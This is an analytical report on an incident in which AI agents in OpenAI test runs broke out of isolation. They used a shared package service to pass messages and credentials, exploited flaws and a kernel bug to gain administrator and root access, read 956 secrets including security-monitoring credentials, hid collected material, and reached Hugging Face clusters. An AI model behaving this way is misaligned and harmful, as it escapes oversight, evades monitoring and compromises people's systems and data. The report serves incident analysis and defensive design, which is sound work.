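OpenAI ran an internal package service so that research workloads could install software without contacting public sites directly. Many workloads shared, by design, one credential for the service.

The credential also let workloads store files that others could read. Agents in separate runs used these files to leave messages for one another, and OpenAI notes that they did not need to exploit a software flaw. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the agents' behaviour, found roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. The shared service connected workloads that had no direct network connection.

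The agents used these messages to exchange credentials. One posted 14 Hugging Face user credentials it had found in a public dataset, and another later used a production credential from the messages to read protected data. If each of 100 isolated workloads has an independent 1% chance of finding a usable credential, sharing everything they find would raise each workload's chance of having one from 1% to about 63%.

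On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in the package service to gain administrator access to the service. Separate credentials would have helped OpenAI trace the misuse to particular workloads, but would not have fixed the flaw.

OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the service unavailable. It rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new workloads. On 13 July, agents used a different flaw to run code inside the rebuilt service and steal its signing key, which let them make their own administrator tokens.

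### The spread on 19 July

OpenAI treats the events of 19 July as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face. Agents that could already run code in one of the package service's containers used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get root on the node hosting it. They then moved through the connected environment, gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster and created a pod with full access to its node.

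They used other stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's secrets-management service, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet. An intruder with the right control-plane credentials can therefore undo network segmentation without attacking a firewall.

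The order of events is not entirely clear. In its narrative, OpenAI describes the takeover of the node before the spread, but its table of events lists the agents as reading the 956 secrets at 14:43 UTC and getting root on the node at 15:59. The agents may already have had access to some of the node's files or obtained the first credentials another way.

On the same day, agents from a different model found the stolen signing key where earlier agents had left it. They used it to make a new administrator token, which the package service accepted six days after the original theft. The agents didn't need to keep a program running inside the service during those six days.

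A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets during those five and a half hours.

### The access graph

The tables below list the main edges of the access graph. The last column covers three remedies (individual identities, narrower permissions and segmentation) and is inferred from how each edge worked. The first table covers Hugging Face.

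| Edge | What created it | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded dataset → worker | Unsafe processing of users' files | None of the three, because the software needed repair |
| Worker → node's identity | Workers could reach the metadata service | Segmentation |
| Node's identity → other nodes | The storage driver's account could create pods anywhere in the cluster | Narrower permissions |
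| Worker's account → access tool's credential | The account could read the secret that contained it | Narrower permissions |
| Access tool's credential → other clusters | Several clusters accepted the same credential | Individual identities, one per cluster |
| VPN key → internal network | Any machine could use the key repeatedly | Individual identities |
| Signing key → private files | A compromised workload could read the key | Narrower permissions |
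| Repository credential → changes to source code | The credential allowed writing as well as reading | Narrower permissions |

The second table covers OpenAI.

| Edge | What created it | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload → other workloads | Workloads could write to the package service and read what others wrote | Narrower permissions |
| Workload → control of the package service | Flaws in the service's software | None of the three |
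| Package service → outside networks | The service could make connections that the workloads could not | Segmentation |
| Copied signing key → control of the package service again | The key still worked six days after the theft | None of the three, because OpenAI had to replace the key |
| Package service → its node | A known kernel flaw | None of the three, though a patch or a virtual machine might have |
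| Node → control of the cluster | Powerful credentials within the node's reach | Probably narrower permissions |
| Stolen cloud credentials → 956 secrets | The credentials could read far more than one program needed | Narrower permissions |

One of the three remedies would have removed seven of the eight edges at Hugging Face, but only four of the seven at OpenAI, where software flaws played a larger part. The counts depend on how one divides the intrusion into steps, so the comparison is rough.

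Removing a single edge might not have stopped the agents, because they often had another route. At Hugging Face, they could use either the worker's account or the storage driver's much broader rights to get further into the cluster. Narrowing only the driver's permissions would have left the worker's account able to read the access tool's credential. Giving each cluster its own credential looks more useful, because both routes led to the same shared credential. Even then, the agents could have used the VPN key and other stored secrets from the first cluster.

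The agents also tried a different approach whenever something blocked them. An engineer can remove an edge from the graph afterwards and show that the known path disappears, but this doesn't show that agents with thousands of attempts would have failed to find another one.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI confirms root access on at least one Hugging Face node. Summaries of Hugging Face's timeline by noze and trackr.live report a group of malicious pods across eleven nodes. OpenAI may have counted only what it could confirm from its own evidence, since Hugging Face had the logs of the affected machines.

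The accounts of the access tool's credential also differ. OpenAI says the agents read it shortly before midnight on 11 July and used it around midnight. In noze's summary, the credential gave the agents control of several clusters at 22:43 UTC, less than seven hours after their first command on a worker. OpenAI at one point describes the access as administrator-equivalent but limited to reading an inventory, while trackr.live, citing Hugging Face, says the agents gained full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. This difference matters to the clusters' owner because an intruder who can only read an inventory can't start programs.

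OpenAI reports that agents modified a private source repository before somebody closed the pull request and deleted the branch. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. Both statements could be true if Hugging Face was describing what remained after the clean-up.

The sources also disagree about what the number 181 counts. According to noze, the agents reached 181 devices on the internal network, but Tailscale says they added 181 machines to it. Tailscale is probably right, because it makes the VPN and examined how the agents had used the key.

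Outside evidence covers only part of the intrusion. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security vendor, describes 510 files the vendor recovered from two public repositories the agents used for storage. The uploads span about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours. Redwood Research focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, so the account of 19 July rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

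Even complete records of one intrusion couldn't show how often such attacks succeed. Companies rarely publish cases in which an intruder got no further than the first boundary, so there is no comparable group of failed attempts. The agents were looking for test answers, so they had little reason to copy a large model slowly or falsify gradients, and OpenAI describes no attack on the connections between the ranks of a training job. Its report is therefore much better evidence about credentials and shared services than about the communication libraries discussed earlier.

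### What the companies repaired

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face also introduced stricter admission controls, which are checks that a cluster makes before it accepts a new pod. ZenML gives a longer list of changes, several of which match edges in the first table:

- Pods can no longer reach the metadata service.
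- Each cluster has its own credential for the access tool, and the tool no longer gives a single client the full list of clusters.
- More workloads use identities issued to them automatically instead of stored keys.
- Monitoring looks for tokens used from unexpected places.

Hugging Face also replaced credentials for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed. This was a sensible precaution because the agents had hidden much of what they collected. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered.

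Tailscale recommends replacing reusable VPN keys with workload identities. An automated test machine would then prove its identity with a short-lived token from its cloud provider, so an outside machine could not join the network using a copied setting or file. Tailscale acknowledges that it had not made this option obvious enough to customers. Its advice also helps with detection, because the machines that a compromised machine connects to can record the traffic even if the compromised machine sends no logs.

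OpenAI now designs its research infrastructure on the assumption that any individual workload, service or compute node may be compromised, including through an unknown flaw. This is close to the threat model described earlier. Under this assumption, OpenAI also has to treat supporting services, such as the package service, as possible sources of attack.

In the first days after the discovery, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment, required its workloads to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, and initially blocked all their outbound connections. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to have two independent layers of network isolation, at the sandbox and the cluster, and to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. It is also developing a way to quickly stop all runs of a particular test or agent.

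The plan focuses on isolation and monitoring and gives little detail about separate identities for workloads. Isolation addresses many of the flaws in the second table. But some research workloads will still need shared services, so OpenAI will have to decide how to tell workloads apart and what each may do on those services.

The report describes these controls but gives no results from an attempt to break the finished system, and Redwood Research's review did not cover the planned repairs. OpenAI's first repair does provide some evidence, since fixing the known flaws gained OpenAI only a few days. The rebuilt package service started on 6 July with the shared credential removed and the known route to administrator rights blocked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but the agents succeeded about 47 hours after the rebuild, and within a week they had administrator rights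 again.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this assessment after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have been enough. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already led staff to the agents' activity in the package service, and the on-call team advised that the test run did not need to stop. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
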